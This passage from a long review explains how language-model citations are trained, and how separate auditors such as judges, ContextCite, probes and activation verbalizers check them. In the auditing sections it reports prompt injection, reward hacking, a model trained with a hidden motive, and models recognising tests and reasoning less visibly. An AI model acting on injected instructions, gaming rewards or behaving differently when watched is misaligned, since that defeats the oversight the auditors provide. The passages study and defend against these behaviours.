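These rewards all depend on whether a source supports a statement. If the assistant answers from memory and then cites passage 2, it still gets the full reward.

### Rewarding a source for its effect on the answer

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward a citation according to how much the cited text affects the model. Let r be a statement the model has written, C the text in its input, and E the sentences it cites. The method first removes E and measures how far the probability of the statement drops:

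log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

A large drop means that the model needed the cited sentences. The method then removes everything except E and measures how well the probability holds up:

log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

If it holds up well, the cited sentences were enough on their own. When the two are added, log p(r | C) cancels out:

Reward(E) = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

Suppose the warfarin assistant gives its statement a probability of 0.60 when all five passages are in its input. The other figures, also invented, depend on whether the assistant relies on passage 2 or on memory.

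| Case | Probability with only the cited passage | Probability without the cited passage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on passage 2 and cites it | 0.54 | 0.06 | log 9 ≈ 2.20 |
| Relies on passage 2 but cites the diet passage | 0.06 | 0.60 | log 0.1 ≈ −2.30 |
| Answers from memory and cites passage 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | log 1 = 0 |

The calculation requires no human labels or outside judge, because the probabilities come from the model itself. Chuang and colleagues use the reward in two ways. In the first, the model writes a statement, samples ten possible citations for it and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the second, they pair each answer's original citations with the improved ones chosen this way, and train the model to favor the improved version in a single pass. About 2,000 of these pairs worked best, and with 8,000 the model's citations became much longer and less accurate.

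The improved citations also tended to be slightly longer, so the model could have learned simply to cite more. To prevent this, the researchers added random nearby sentences to the shorter citations until the lengths matched. With this step, F1 on one set of questions rose from the starting model's 64.1 to 71.5, whereas without it F1 fell to 60.5.

The LongCite model scored an average F1 of 73.8 in tests. Choosing among ten candidate sets of citations raised the score to 77.5, training raised it to 77.9, and doing both raised it to 79.1. Answers were about as accurate as before. In one example, a statement in a summary of a government report drew on sentences 302, 303 and 306. The model first cited 303, 305 and 306, which had a reward of 0.547. The method chose the correct set instead because it had a higher reward, 0.578.

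SelfCite comes closer than the other methods to rewarding a model for citing what it used. But the benchmark on which it gained 5.3 points still measures whether sources support statements. The result shows that rewarding causal influence makes citations more correct, but not how much more faithful they become to what the model used.

The formula doesn't teach the model to leave out a citation when it answers from memory, because every candidate citation then has a reward near zero and the method still picks the highest. It also handles duplicate sources badly. If two passages contain the same warning, removing either one changes little, so citing only one earns almost no reward, while citing both earns the full reward.

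### Giving the citation marker a meaning

A language model initially treats a marker such as "[2]" as a bracketed number with no fixed connection to the second passage. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) argues that this weak connection causes misplaced and invented citations, and that better training examples alone won't fix it. The researchers instead change how the model treats the marker.

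Language models represent each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. C2-Cite turns each citation marker into a single token and replaces its embedding with the average of the token embeddings in the passage it refers to. As the model writes, a small classifier predicts whether the next token should be an ordinary word or a citation. If it should be a citation, the model compares its current activations with the embedding of each passage and cites the closest match. C2-Cite also trains the model to attend to recent citations when it writes the words that follow.

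Yu and colleagues tested the method on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, using three sets of questions. Average citation F1 was 53.2, compared with 50.3 for the best earlier method they tested and 32.8 for the same model fine-tuned on the same data without the changes. Restoring the ordinary marker embeddings lowered F1 on one set of questions from 75.3 to 48.8, so a large part of the improvement comes from putting the passage's content into the marker. That content is stored as an average, which ignores word order, so it probably captures the passage's topic better than its exact claim. The method also favors the passage that most resembles what the model is writing, whether or not the model used it.

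Yu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on cited answers made a model's answers less accurate, while Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. Yu and colleagues suggest that the citation markers disrupt habits the model learned in its original training. The training mix may matter too. Zhang and colleagues included 76,000 ordinary examples, and Chuang and colleagues suspect that leaving such examples out caused a similar loss of accuracy in one of their experiments.

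### Citing the training data

When the warfarin assistant answers from memory, its true source is a document in its training data, not one of the five passages in its input. Khalifa and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to train a model to cite such documents. They further trained an existing model on documents with identifiers attached, then fine-tuned it on questions about some of those documents, with answers that ended in the right identifier. They then tested whether it could cite the other documents.

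The 100,000 documents contained facts about invented people. One document stated that Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams. Its identifier, bro-goo-aus-joh, came from the surnames of the four people in the document. When asked where Johnston works, the model had to give both the employer and the identifier. It learned to do this reasonably well, but attaching the identifier once, at the end of each document, wasn't enough to make it cite documents outside the fine-tuning set. It also needed to see each document several times with the sentences in a different order.

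Real documents are harder because they express facts in many ways. Another team's paper, *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), used Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents, with titles as identifiers. It calls the simple approach of adding the title to the end of the text passive indexing. This teaches the model which title follows a particular run of words. But a question about the document rarely repeats those words, and the answer may paraphrase a fact or combine several.

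Their alternative, active indexing, uses another language model to write practice material in two directions. Forward material trains the model to recall a document's facts from its title. For the warfarin case, a question might name the page on drug interactions and ask what it contains about ibuprofen. Backward material trains the model to identify the titles from the facts. The other model receives related extracts from several documents and writes a task that requires combining them, along with an answer that cites the right title for each fact. In the main experiments, the practice material was about seven times as long as the original documents.

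Huang and colleagues tested what each method had taught by asking models trained on the fictional documents to name the right title in response to different prompts.

| What the model received | Passive indexing | Passive indexing, more repetition | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole document | 27.0% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Part of the document | 5.8% | 10.6% | 72.8% |
| A question and the correct answer | 8.6% | 6.6% | 66.4% |
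| A question and the model's own answer | 7.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% |

With more repetition, the passive model became much better at recognizing whole documents but slightly worse at citing a source for its own answers. Paraphrasing the facts helped less than active indexing, so the model also needs practice in using the titles. Even when hundreds of other titles resembled the answer more closely than the right one did, 40% of the model's citations were correct, so it wasn't just guessing from the wording of titles.

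In the main tests, with all the documents together, active indexing raised citation precision from 2.4% to 32.6% on scientific papers and from 2.4% to 24.4% on the fictional documents. Larger models can also cite poorly. GPT-4.1, prompted with three examples, answered the science questions far more accurately but cited none of the papers correctly, though the comparison is uneven because the software restricted only the smaller models to real titles. These tests count a citation as wrong if it names any document other than the expected one, so they may reject some that support the answer. Even so, most citations were wrong, and a hospital would need much higher precision.

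Even when a model cites a correct title, it may also have learned the fact elsewhere. Thousands of pages mention that warfarin and ibuprofen interact, so a model could learn this from one page and cite another. The fictional documents provide the cleanest evidence because the model could not have seen their contents anywhere else. Precision was lower on them than on the papers.

Citing from memory could still be useful when search fails. Huang and colleagues found that it worked better than citing retrieved documents when retrieval was poor, but worse when retrieval was good. Systems that combined the two generally did best.

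### Whether readers check

A citation protects a reader only if someone checks it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how citations affect trust. They asked 303 people recruited online to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the study's website cut to three sentences. Each participant saw zero, one or five citations per answer. Some participants saw links to relevant web search results, while others saw random links from earlier participants' questions.

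Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five wasn't statistically significant. After adjusting for demographics, Ding and colleagues estimated that citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that random links lowered it by 0.27. People therefore still trusted an answer with irrelevant links slightly more than one with none.

Participants hovered over a link, which displayed its address, for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%. Even this overstates how often they checked the sources, since they could see an address without reading the page. When participants did hover, answers with random links lost their advantage, averaging a rating of 7.55. Participants who hovered also tended to give lower ratings, but this may be because people check answers they already doubt.

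The effects are small, and the participants had little reason to check answers to questions they had made up for a survey. A carer deciding about a drug has more at stake. Trust ratings also don't show whether people act on wrong answers. In a controlled experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, while sources made them rely less on incorrect ones. Citations may therefore make a chatbot seem more trustworthy overall and still help some readers catch its mistakes.

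The experiment by Ding and colleagues weakens the claim that citations keep a model honest because readers can check them. If readers rate answers with irrelevant links almost as highly as answers with relevant ones, training on their ratings does little to encourage accurate citation. Software can check every link that readers skip, but then the protection comes from an auditor as well as from the citation.

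## The case for a separate auditor

Citation training usually rewards the warfarin assistant for citing a passage that fits its answer, whether or not it used that passage to produce the answer. Developers can instead train a separate auditor to find bad citations, and its reward need not depend on whether a reader accepts the answer.

Separation also makes faults easier to find and repair. Anyone can test an auditor on cases with known faults, for example by planting an unsupported sentence in every tenth answer and counting how many the auditor flags. If it misses too many, its developers can replace it without changing the assistant. Repairing a built-in explanation usually means retraining the assistant, which may also change its answers. A hospital that only buys access to the assistant can't retrain it, but it can commission an auditor from another company, or two from different companies,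 and investigate the answers on which they disagree.

With a separate auditor, the target model also doesn't have to explain its answers. Having to cite can make a model's answers worse, as it did for GPT-4o in the LongCite tests, though training can prevent this. An auditor that only reports on a finished answer can't make it worse. The operator can also audit only a sample of answers, or only those about medicines, whereas a model that reasons and cites as it writes uses extra computation for every answer.

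These benefits depend on the auditor making different mistakes from the model it checks. Suppose 10% of an assistant's citations are wrong, and the auditor missed 20% of the bad citations planted in a test. If it catches the assistant's own mistakes at the same rate, 2% of all citations will be wrong and unnoticed. But the assistant's mistakes may be the ones that look right to any language model trained on similar text. If the auditor misses 80% of them, 8% of all citations will be wrong and unnoticed, so the audit will have achieved little. Hiring a different company to do the audit doesn't guarantee different mistakes, because companies train their models on many of the same web pages.

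Some auditors need only the text of an answer, while others have to rerun the target model or read its activations.

### Finding evidence for a finished answer

Post hoc citation systems look for sources after the model has written its text. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on generating text with evidence. Among the approaches that use outside sources, 58% retrieve documents before the model writes, and 18% search for evidence for each claim afterwards.

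An influential early system of the second type is RARR, which Luyu Gao, Zhuyun Dai and colleagues introduced in 2022. Suppose the assistant, working without any passages, drafts this sentence: "Ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in people on warfarin, but paracetamol is safe at any dose." A typical pipeline would handle it in four steps:

1. It splits the draft into claims that can be true or false separately. There are two here. If the second had begun with "it", the pipeline would have to put "paracetamol" back in, because the next step deals with each claim alone.
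2. It retrieves evidence. RARR writes questions about the draft, such as whether paracetamol has a maximum dose, and sends them to a web search engine. Searching for the claim itself might mostly find pages that repeat it.
3. It tests entailment, which means asking whether the retrieved passage, if true, would make the claim true. The passage may support the claim, contradict it or do neither.
4. It acts on the result. The claim about ibuprofen gets a citation. The claim about paracetamol contradicts a page that gives a daily maximum, so the pipeline changes "at any dose" to "within the recommended dose" and cites that page.

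RARR also rejected edits that changed too much of the draft. Without this limit, an editor could replace any answer with the evidence itself, and the result would be fully supported.

Later systems improved individual steps. PURR (2023) has a language model corrupt good sentences, then trains a smaller editor, which takes less compute to run, to restore them. FActScore (2023) splits long answers into very short statements and reports the share that a reference source supports. SAFE, a 2024 system from Google DeepMind, lets a language model run several searches on a claim before judging it, so it can follow up when the first results are unhelpful.

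A post hoc citation can supply evidence that the target model never had. This is useful when the model answers from memory, because a carer can check the claim even if nobody can trace where the model learned it. But the citation shows only that a source agrees with the claim, not where the answer came from. A search that finds no source is also only weak evidence against the claim, since the claim may be true and the search poor.

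### Language models as judges

Many pipelines use a language model as a judge for the entailment step. The same method can grade whole answers or reasoning traces. A developer writes a prompt with the question, the text to examine, any evidence, and the criteria for a verdict. The judge might label each claim as supported or unsupported, or score a trace from 0 to 100 for signs of cheating. The developer then compares its verdicts with human labels on a sample and sets the score at which the system raises an alarm.

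Judges are popular because changing what they look for takes only a new instruction. A judge that checks claims about drugs can switch to checking for missing safety warnings without further training. It needs to be tested again, though, because its accuracy on one task is weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

Reviewing a judge's false alarms can cost more than running the judge. Suppose 40 of 1,000 answers contain an unsupported claim, and a judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 960. It flags 36 bad answers and 48 good ones, so a pharmacist who reviews them will find that more than half are fine. Raising the threshold for flagging an answer would save the pharmacist time but let more bad answers through.

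The two designs work together when a judge audits the target by reading its reasoning trace. Korbak and colleagues recommend using such judges alongside existing safety methods to look for an intent to misbehave, but they acknowledge that some misbehavior will go unnoticed. A judge can't report an influence that the trace leaves out, such as the effect of a patient's sex in the thyroid experiments by Bürger and colleagues.

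### Removing passages and rerunning the model

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) introduce *ContextCite*, a method that estimates which parts of the input led a model to write a particular statement. They call this contributive attribution, as opposed to corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support the statement.

The difference matters most when the model misreads a source. Suppose a passage says that vitamin K weakens warfarin's effect, but the model writes that vitamin K strengthens it. A search for support in the passages would find nothing, but ContextCite could point to the sentence the model misread, and a reader could then see what went wrong.

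Like LIME, the method repeatedly removes random parts of the input, in this case whole passages or sentences within them, and measures how probable the original statement is each time. The model processes the original answer again instead of writing a new one, and the software records the probability of each word given the remaining input and the earlier words of the answer.

Suppose the assistant has three passages and, in this version of the example, does use them. Passage 1 is about doses, passage 2 contains the warning about ibuprofen, and passage 3 is a leaflet on painkillers that mentions bleeding in passing. The statement to explain is "ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding". Three passages have only eight possible combinations, so the method can try them all.

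| Passages kept | Probability of the statement | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | −2.0 |
| 1 | 0.13 | −1.9 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −1.0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.29 | −0.9 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.88 | 2.0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.89 | 2.1 |

The last column converts each probability p to log(p/(1 − p)). Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, which makes them awkward to fit with a straight line, but log-odds have no such limits. ContextCite then looks for a simple formula that predicts them:

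log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃

Each v is 1 if the input includes that passage and 0 if not. The weights w are the attributions. In the table, adding passage 1 always raises the log-odds by 0.1, adding passage 2 by 3.0, and adding passage 3 by 1.0, so an ordinary fit gives exactly those weights, with b = −2.0. A weight of 3.0 means that adding passage 2 multiplies the odds of the statement by about 20.

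ContextCite uses a sparse fit called LASSO, which pushes small weights to zero. It minimizes

(1/2n) Σ (actual log-odds − predicted log-odds)² + λ Σ |w|

where n is the number of ablations and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. With λ = 0.05, the penalty takes 0.2 off each weight here and stops at zero. The final attributions are 0 for passage 1, 2.8 for passage 2 and 0.8 for passage 3.

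The sparse fit matters more when the input is long. In one of the paper's examples, the input had 98 sentences, which can be kept or removed in about 3 × 10²⁹ combinations. ContextCite tested 32 of them at random, which was enough because only two sentences had much effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement typically depends on a handful of sources.

If the assistant had answered from memory, the statement would have been about as probable in every row of the table. All three weights would then be close to zero, and ContextCite would correctly attribute the statement to none of the passages.

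Random ablation also handles duplicate passages better than removing one passage at a time, which gives each duplicate a score of zero. Suppose passages 2 and 3 contain the same warning, and either one is enough to raise the log-odds from −2 to 2. An ordinary fit to all four combinations gives each passage a weight of 2, so both get credit. But because the formula adds separate effects, it can't represent that either passage is enough, and it predicts 3 when both are present and −1 when both are missing, instead of 2 and −2.

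### Testing the attributions

ContextCite's formula is a second model that imitates the first, so Rudin's objection to such models applies to it. But the formula covers only a single answer, and an auditor can test it on new ablations.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues did this in two ways. They removed the one, three or five sources with the highest attributions and measured how far the log-probability of the statement fell. They also removed random sets of sources and checked whether the attributions correctly ranked the effects of these removals. The tests covered two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three sets of tasks: questions about a Wikipedia article, questions that required combining several documents, and summaries of news stories.

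With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or outperformed every alternative, including removing one source at a time and choosing the source whose wording was most similar to the statement. Another alternative averaged attention weights, which determine how much a transformer draws on each earlier token when it computes the next. This worked almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini, so an auditor can't assume that a shortcut tested on one model will work on another.

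Attributions can also make a judge more accurate. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer questions, used ContextCite to find the sources that most influenced each answer, and asked the same model whether those sources showed the answer was correct. The model distinguished right answers from wrong ones substantially better with only those sources than with the whole input. A statement is more likely to be wrong if the sources that produced it don't support it, and the shorter input makes a mismatch easier to detect.

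The method also detects prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for the model in a web page or document. In the tests, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. A check for supporting evidence could easily miss the instruction, because an instruction to ignore the other passages doesn't have to resemble the answer it causes.

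### Cheaper ways to find influential text

Rerunning the model 32 times for each answer would be expensive for a service with millions of users. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes shortcuts that speed up the simpler method of removing one source at a time. A smaller model can run these tests in place of the target model, or it can select a fraction of the sources for the target to test. Using a smaller model or selecting fewer sources saves more time but makes the attributions less faithful.

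Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, do most of the work in advance. A transformer has many attention heads, components that each assign their own attention weights. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a kicker's field goals in an American football game, one head concentrated on the three distances that appeared in the answer, while others gave high weights to apparently unrelated words. Averaging all the heads mixes useful ones with useless ones. Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each:

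score of a source = Σ (reliance on a head × that head's attention to the source)

To learn these levels of reliance, AT2 performs 32 ablations on each of 2,000 training examples, or 64,000 reruns in total. It can then score a new answer without further ablations, in less than half the time of one rerun, and about as well as the full method does with many ablations. The training examples don't have to come from the same task, since AT2 performed similarly after training on a general collection.

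AT2 can also trace an answer back to sentences in the model's own reasoning trace. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on a small DeepSeek reasoning model, using questions that required reasoning about a passage and questions about global opinion. A hospital could use it to see whether the assistant's "no" depended on the sentence about bleeding or on an earlier remark that this is a well-known interaction. However, AT2 requires closer access to the model because it needs the attention weights, which outsiders normally can't get from a company's private model.

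### Matching an answer to training data

When ContextCite attributes a statement to none of the passages, the next step is to look in the training data. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's OLMo models, whose public training data runs to trillions of tokens. Its index can find any exact sequence of words in that data within seconds. OLMoTrace looks for the longest stretches of an answer that also occur word for word in the training data, keeps the more distinctive ones, and displays documents that contain them.

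A match shows that the model could have learned those words from that document, but not that the document caused the answer. "Raises the risk of bleeding" may occur on thousands of pages, and deleting the displayed one from the training data would probably not change the answer. The page that contributed most to what the model learned about warfarin and ibuprofen may have used different words, in which case OLMoTrace would miss it. The model may also have put together a common phrase by itself. OLMoTrace's developers warn against treating the documents as causes, or even as supporting evidence.

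A causal test would require retraining the model without the document, which takes far too much computation to do for each answer. Barez and colleagues therefore treat exact matching separately from methods that estimate how a model's weights or predictions would change with different training data. Exact matching can still find copied text or show whether a surprising claim appears in the data. But it requires the complete training data, which the companies behind the leading models don't publish.

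### Probes for known patterns

Auditors that read activations can find information that never reaches the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team considers this increasingly urgent because more capable models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the traces of GPT-6 Astra are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models write down less of their reasoning, an auditor that reads only text will have less evidence to use, however well its developers build it.

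A linear probe is the simplest auditor of this kind. It is a small classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results together and converts the total into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. With activations of 2 and −1, weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and b = −1.5, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 1, and the probability is 0.73. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of activations.

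To build a probe, a developer collects examples with and without some property, runs them through the target model and records the activations. Training then finds the weights that best separate the two groups. To detect answers from memory, the developer could use ablation, which is slow, to label past answers by whether they depended on the passages. A probe trained on those labels would then check new answers with little extra computation, because the target model computes the activations anyway.

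Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring instead of doing the task. Goodfire found a clear pattern in the activations that accompanies reward hacking, and trained probes to detect it in real time. The company sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The finding is also a correlation, and a probe can detect reward hacking well without identifying its cause.

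A probe can only detect what its developer thought to label. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried to avoid labels by using individual neurons, the units inside each layer whose values are among the model's activations. They chose neurons based on which passages activated them most and how the neurons affected the model's output. In models with public weights, these neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that had been trained further.

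Another approach reads many concepts at once. The Jacobian lens, from Anthropic, estimates how small changes in a layer's activations affect the words the model is likely to produce. It averages these estimates over many positions in many texts to get one fixed conversion from activations to words. Very noisy estimates at some positions spoil the average, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort the activations into groups and largely discard the groups that give poor results. They report a preliminary finding that the new version more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The output is still a list of words, and somebody has to work out how they fit together.

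### Translating activations into text

Some auditors produce sentences instead. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Their developers need to know the correct answers in advance, so they can train the oracles only on facts that someone can look up in the other model's input, such as the instructions it had just received.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train without such answers. They make two copies of the target model. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation from the target (here, the whole list of numbers for one token at one layer) and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the numbers. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction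 is close. This pushes the verbalizer to include important information, because leaving it out makes the reconstruction worse.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the descriptions are no help in reconstructing the activations, and a score of 1 means perfect reconstruction. Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first taught them to convert between activations and summaries of the text up to that point. This gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8. Even the best descriptions therefore leave out a substantial part of each activation.

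This reward doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true, so the two copies could develop a private code, as the models of Anwar and colleagues might have. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discourage this by starting from ordinary summaries and penalizing large changes in how the verbalizer writes. The descriptions stayed readable and became more informative during training, but they still contain false details. For example, when a text refers to a historical dynasty, a description may name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs in the descriptions of several neighboring tokens is more likely to be true.

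The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were connected to what the model did next. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second, the description already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model no longer ended with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This is causal evidence that the description had captured part of a plan, although the plan was evidently stored in more than one place.

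In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the idea that the user was really a native speaker of that language, well before the model wrote anything in it. This led the researchers to faulty training data, where someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. An auditor that reads text could have reported the wrong language, but the descriptions suggested where to look for the cause.

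If the warfarin assistant's input puts the question before the passages, the activations at the end of the question can't contain anything from the passages, because this kind of transformer processes text in order. A description of those activations that mentions bleeding would therefore suggest that the model already had information about the interaction, though only an intervention could show that it used that information in its answer.

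### Hidden motives and suspected tests

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, and an automated auditor had to identify it. In earlier experiments, auditors had succeeded by tracing the habits back to the training data, which this auditor could not access. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the verbalizer's descriptions, compared with less than 3% when it had only other tools.

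The descriptions made success at least four times as likely, but the auditor still failed more than five times out of six. Anthropic calls the test a toy model and interprets the results cautiously. Still, the test shows an advantage of separate auditors in practice, because the researchers knew the right answer and could compare several auditors on the same target.

The company also used the descriptions to look for signs that a model's activations represented a situation as a test. In trials of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of cases showed such signs, although the model never mentioned a test in writing. The signs appeared in 26% of cases for a popular set of coding problems and in less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can check these numbers directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the measure indirectly by making some of the tests more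 realistic. The signs became rarer, as they should if the measure is sound.

If a model behaves well in an audit because it has recognized the test, that behavior is poor evidence of what it will do in use. A judge that reads only the model's answers and traces would have no reason for concern.

By December 2026, these methods had moved into everyday use. According to Lindsey, the team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but translating activations into text was proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The team had turned to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al.,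 2025), which described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly.

Both decisions suit the case for auditors, since an alarm can be useful without a full explanation of the network. They also mean that this kind of auditor may warn the hospital that an answer probably came from memory, but can't yet fully explain what caused the model to give it.

### Access and cost

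The hospital can always check the text of an answer against medical sources. It can use ContextCite only if it can see the passages, change them, and obtain the probability of the original wording, and many commercial services don't provide that probability. Without it, the hospital could repeat the question with different passages removed and count how often the answer changes, but this takes more reruns and gives a rougher result. Probes and verbalizers require the model's activations, so in practice the developer has to run them or grant special access. An auditor that depends on the developer's permission and software has better evidence about what caused an answer than one that reads only text, but it is less independent.

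The methods also differ in when they need the most resources. A probe takes a lot of resources to prepare but very few to run, while a judge needs little preparation but costs money for every answer. Verbalizers take a lot of resources both to prepare and to run. They write hundreds of tokens about each activation, and Anthropic considers it impractical to run them on every token of a long conversation. A service could run a probe on every answer and use a verbalizer only on the few that the probe flags.

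| Auditor | What it needs | Question it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post hoc citation | The answer and a collection of sources | Does a source support this claim? | A search and one or more model calls for each claim |
| Language-model judge | The answer or trace, and criteria | Does this text meet the criteria? | A model call for each text, and human review of false alarms |
| ContextCite | The input, the ability to rerun the target, and the probability of its answer | Which passages made this statement more probable? | About 32 reruns or more for each answer |
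| AT2 | The target's weights and attention weights | Which passages or reasoning steps probably influenced this statement? | About 64,000 reruns in advance, then less than one rerun for each answer |
| OLMoTrace | The answer and the complete training data | Which training documents contain the same words? | Building and storing a very large index |
| Linear probe | Activations and labeled examples | Do the activations contain a known pattern? | Collecting the labels, then very little |
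| Activation-to-text model | Activations, and copies of the target to train | What information might this activation contain? | Training two models, then hundreds of tokens for each activation |

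## Which design produces better citations?

Both designs can attach passage 2 to the warfarin answer, but one may find the right source more often. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared them directly in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*. They call the built-in design generation-time citation because the model cites as it writes.

The researchers tested four generation-time methods and four post hoc methods on four datasets. In each group, one method relied on prompting alone, one on fine-tuning and one on retrieval, while the fourth, which they call advanced, added further steps to retrieval. The advanced generation-time method, CoT Citation, has the model reason step by step as it answers and cites. The advanced post hoc method, CEG, searches for evidence repeatedly, then attaches citations and verifies them. Seven of the eight methods used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open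 model from Meta.

### Coverage and correctness

Each dataset lists the sources that a response should cite. Precision is the share of a system's citations that are on the list, and recall is the share of the list that the system cites. Saxena and colleagues use the harmonic mean of the two, known as the F1 score, and call it citation correctness. If the list has four sources and the system cites two of them and nothing else, precision is 100%, recall is 50% and citation correctness is 67%. This measure is stricter than checking whether a source supports a statement, because citing a good source that isn't on the list counts as an error.

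The paper defines coverage as the proportion of listed sources that appear in the response. This sounds the same as recall, yet on one dataset CEG had a recall of 32% and a coverage of 75%. The paper doesn't explain the gap, so coverage is hard to interpret alone, though it is useful for comparing systems.

On ALCE, a set of open questions, the advanced post hoc method reached 75% coverage and 42% correctness, compared with 37% and 21% for the advanced generation-time method. On FEVER, a set of short factual claims to verify, generation-time citation reached 94% correctness but only 27% coverage, while post hoc citation reached 74% coverage and about 75% correctness (76.6% in the results table). The generation-time method also had perfect precision and 88% recall on FEVER, which is hard to reconcile with such low coverage unless it cited sources for only about a quarter of the claims and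 was nearly always right when it did.

Correctness differed little on the other two datasets. On LongBench-Cite, which has questions about long documents, it was 12% for both designs. On REASONS, which has sentences from scientific papers, it was 26% for post hoc citation and 27% for generation-time citation. Post hoc coverage was 13 points higher on LongBench-Cite and 2 points higher on REASONS. Saxena and colleagues recommend post hoc citation as the default for high-stakes uses, and generation-time citation where precision matters most, such as strict claim verification.

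However, CoT Citation and CEG differ in much more than when they cite. The simpler retrieval methods are more closely matched to each other, because both add the same kind of search to the same model.

| Dataset | Correctness, generation-time | Correctness, post hoc | Coverage, generation-time | Coverage, post hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 32% | 34% | 34% | 62% |
| LongBench-Cite | 17% | 9% | 58% | 78% |
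| REASONS | 28% | 27% | 80% | 81% |
| FEVER | 77% | 67% | 70% | 75% |

Post hoc citation still has higher coverage on every dataset, but its lead in correctness on ALCE shrinks to 2 points, and generation-time citation leads on the other three datasets. CoT Citation represented its design poorly on ALCE, where it scored 11 points below the simpler method. Speed also depended on the method. CoT Citation took 17 seconds per ALCE question and CEG took 6, but with simple retrieval the generation-time method was faster.

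Even the closer comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the researchers had to adapt each dataset to the design it wasn't built for. On FEVER, for example, the generation-time system had to write out the claim with a citation, while the post hoc system attached a citation to a fixed claim.

### Search matters more than timing

Adding retrieval raised correctness on FEVER from 27% to 77% for generation-time citation and from 21% to 67% for post hoc citation. With retrieval, the two designs were only 10 points apart. On LongBench-Cite, retrieval raised coverage from 11% to 58% for generation-time citation and from 6% to 78% for post hoc citation. A hospital with a limited budget would therefore do better to improve its search step before choosing between the two designs.

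In one odd exception on ALCE, post hoc prompting without retrieval scored 88% for correctness, with perfect precision, and adding retrieval cut the score to 34%. Saxena and colleagues don't discuss this. A quirk in the scoring seems the more likely explanation, since a small model is unlikely to pick sources flawlessly without a search step and then lose that ability when it gets one.

Two annotators from a university library also rated 100 responses for each combination of method and dataset. The cited sources backed every claim in 78% of post hoc responses and 69% of generation-time ones. The annotators counted a citation as hallucinated if it was invented or pointed outside the dataset's own collection, and they found such citations in 37% of post hoc responses and 41% of generation-time ones. Since 78% and 37% add up to 115%, at least 15% of post hoc responses had both full support and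 a "hallucinated" citation, so some of those citations may have been harmless. The averages pool strong methods with weak ones, so they don't isolate the effect of timing.

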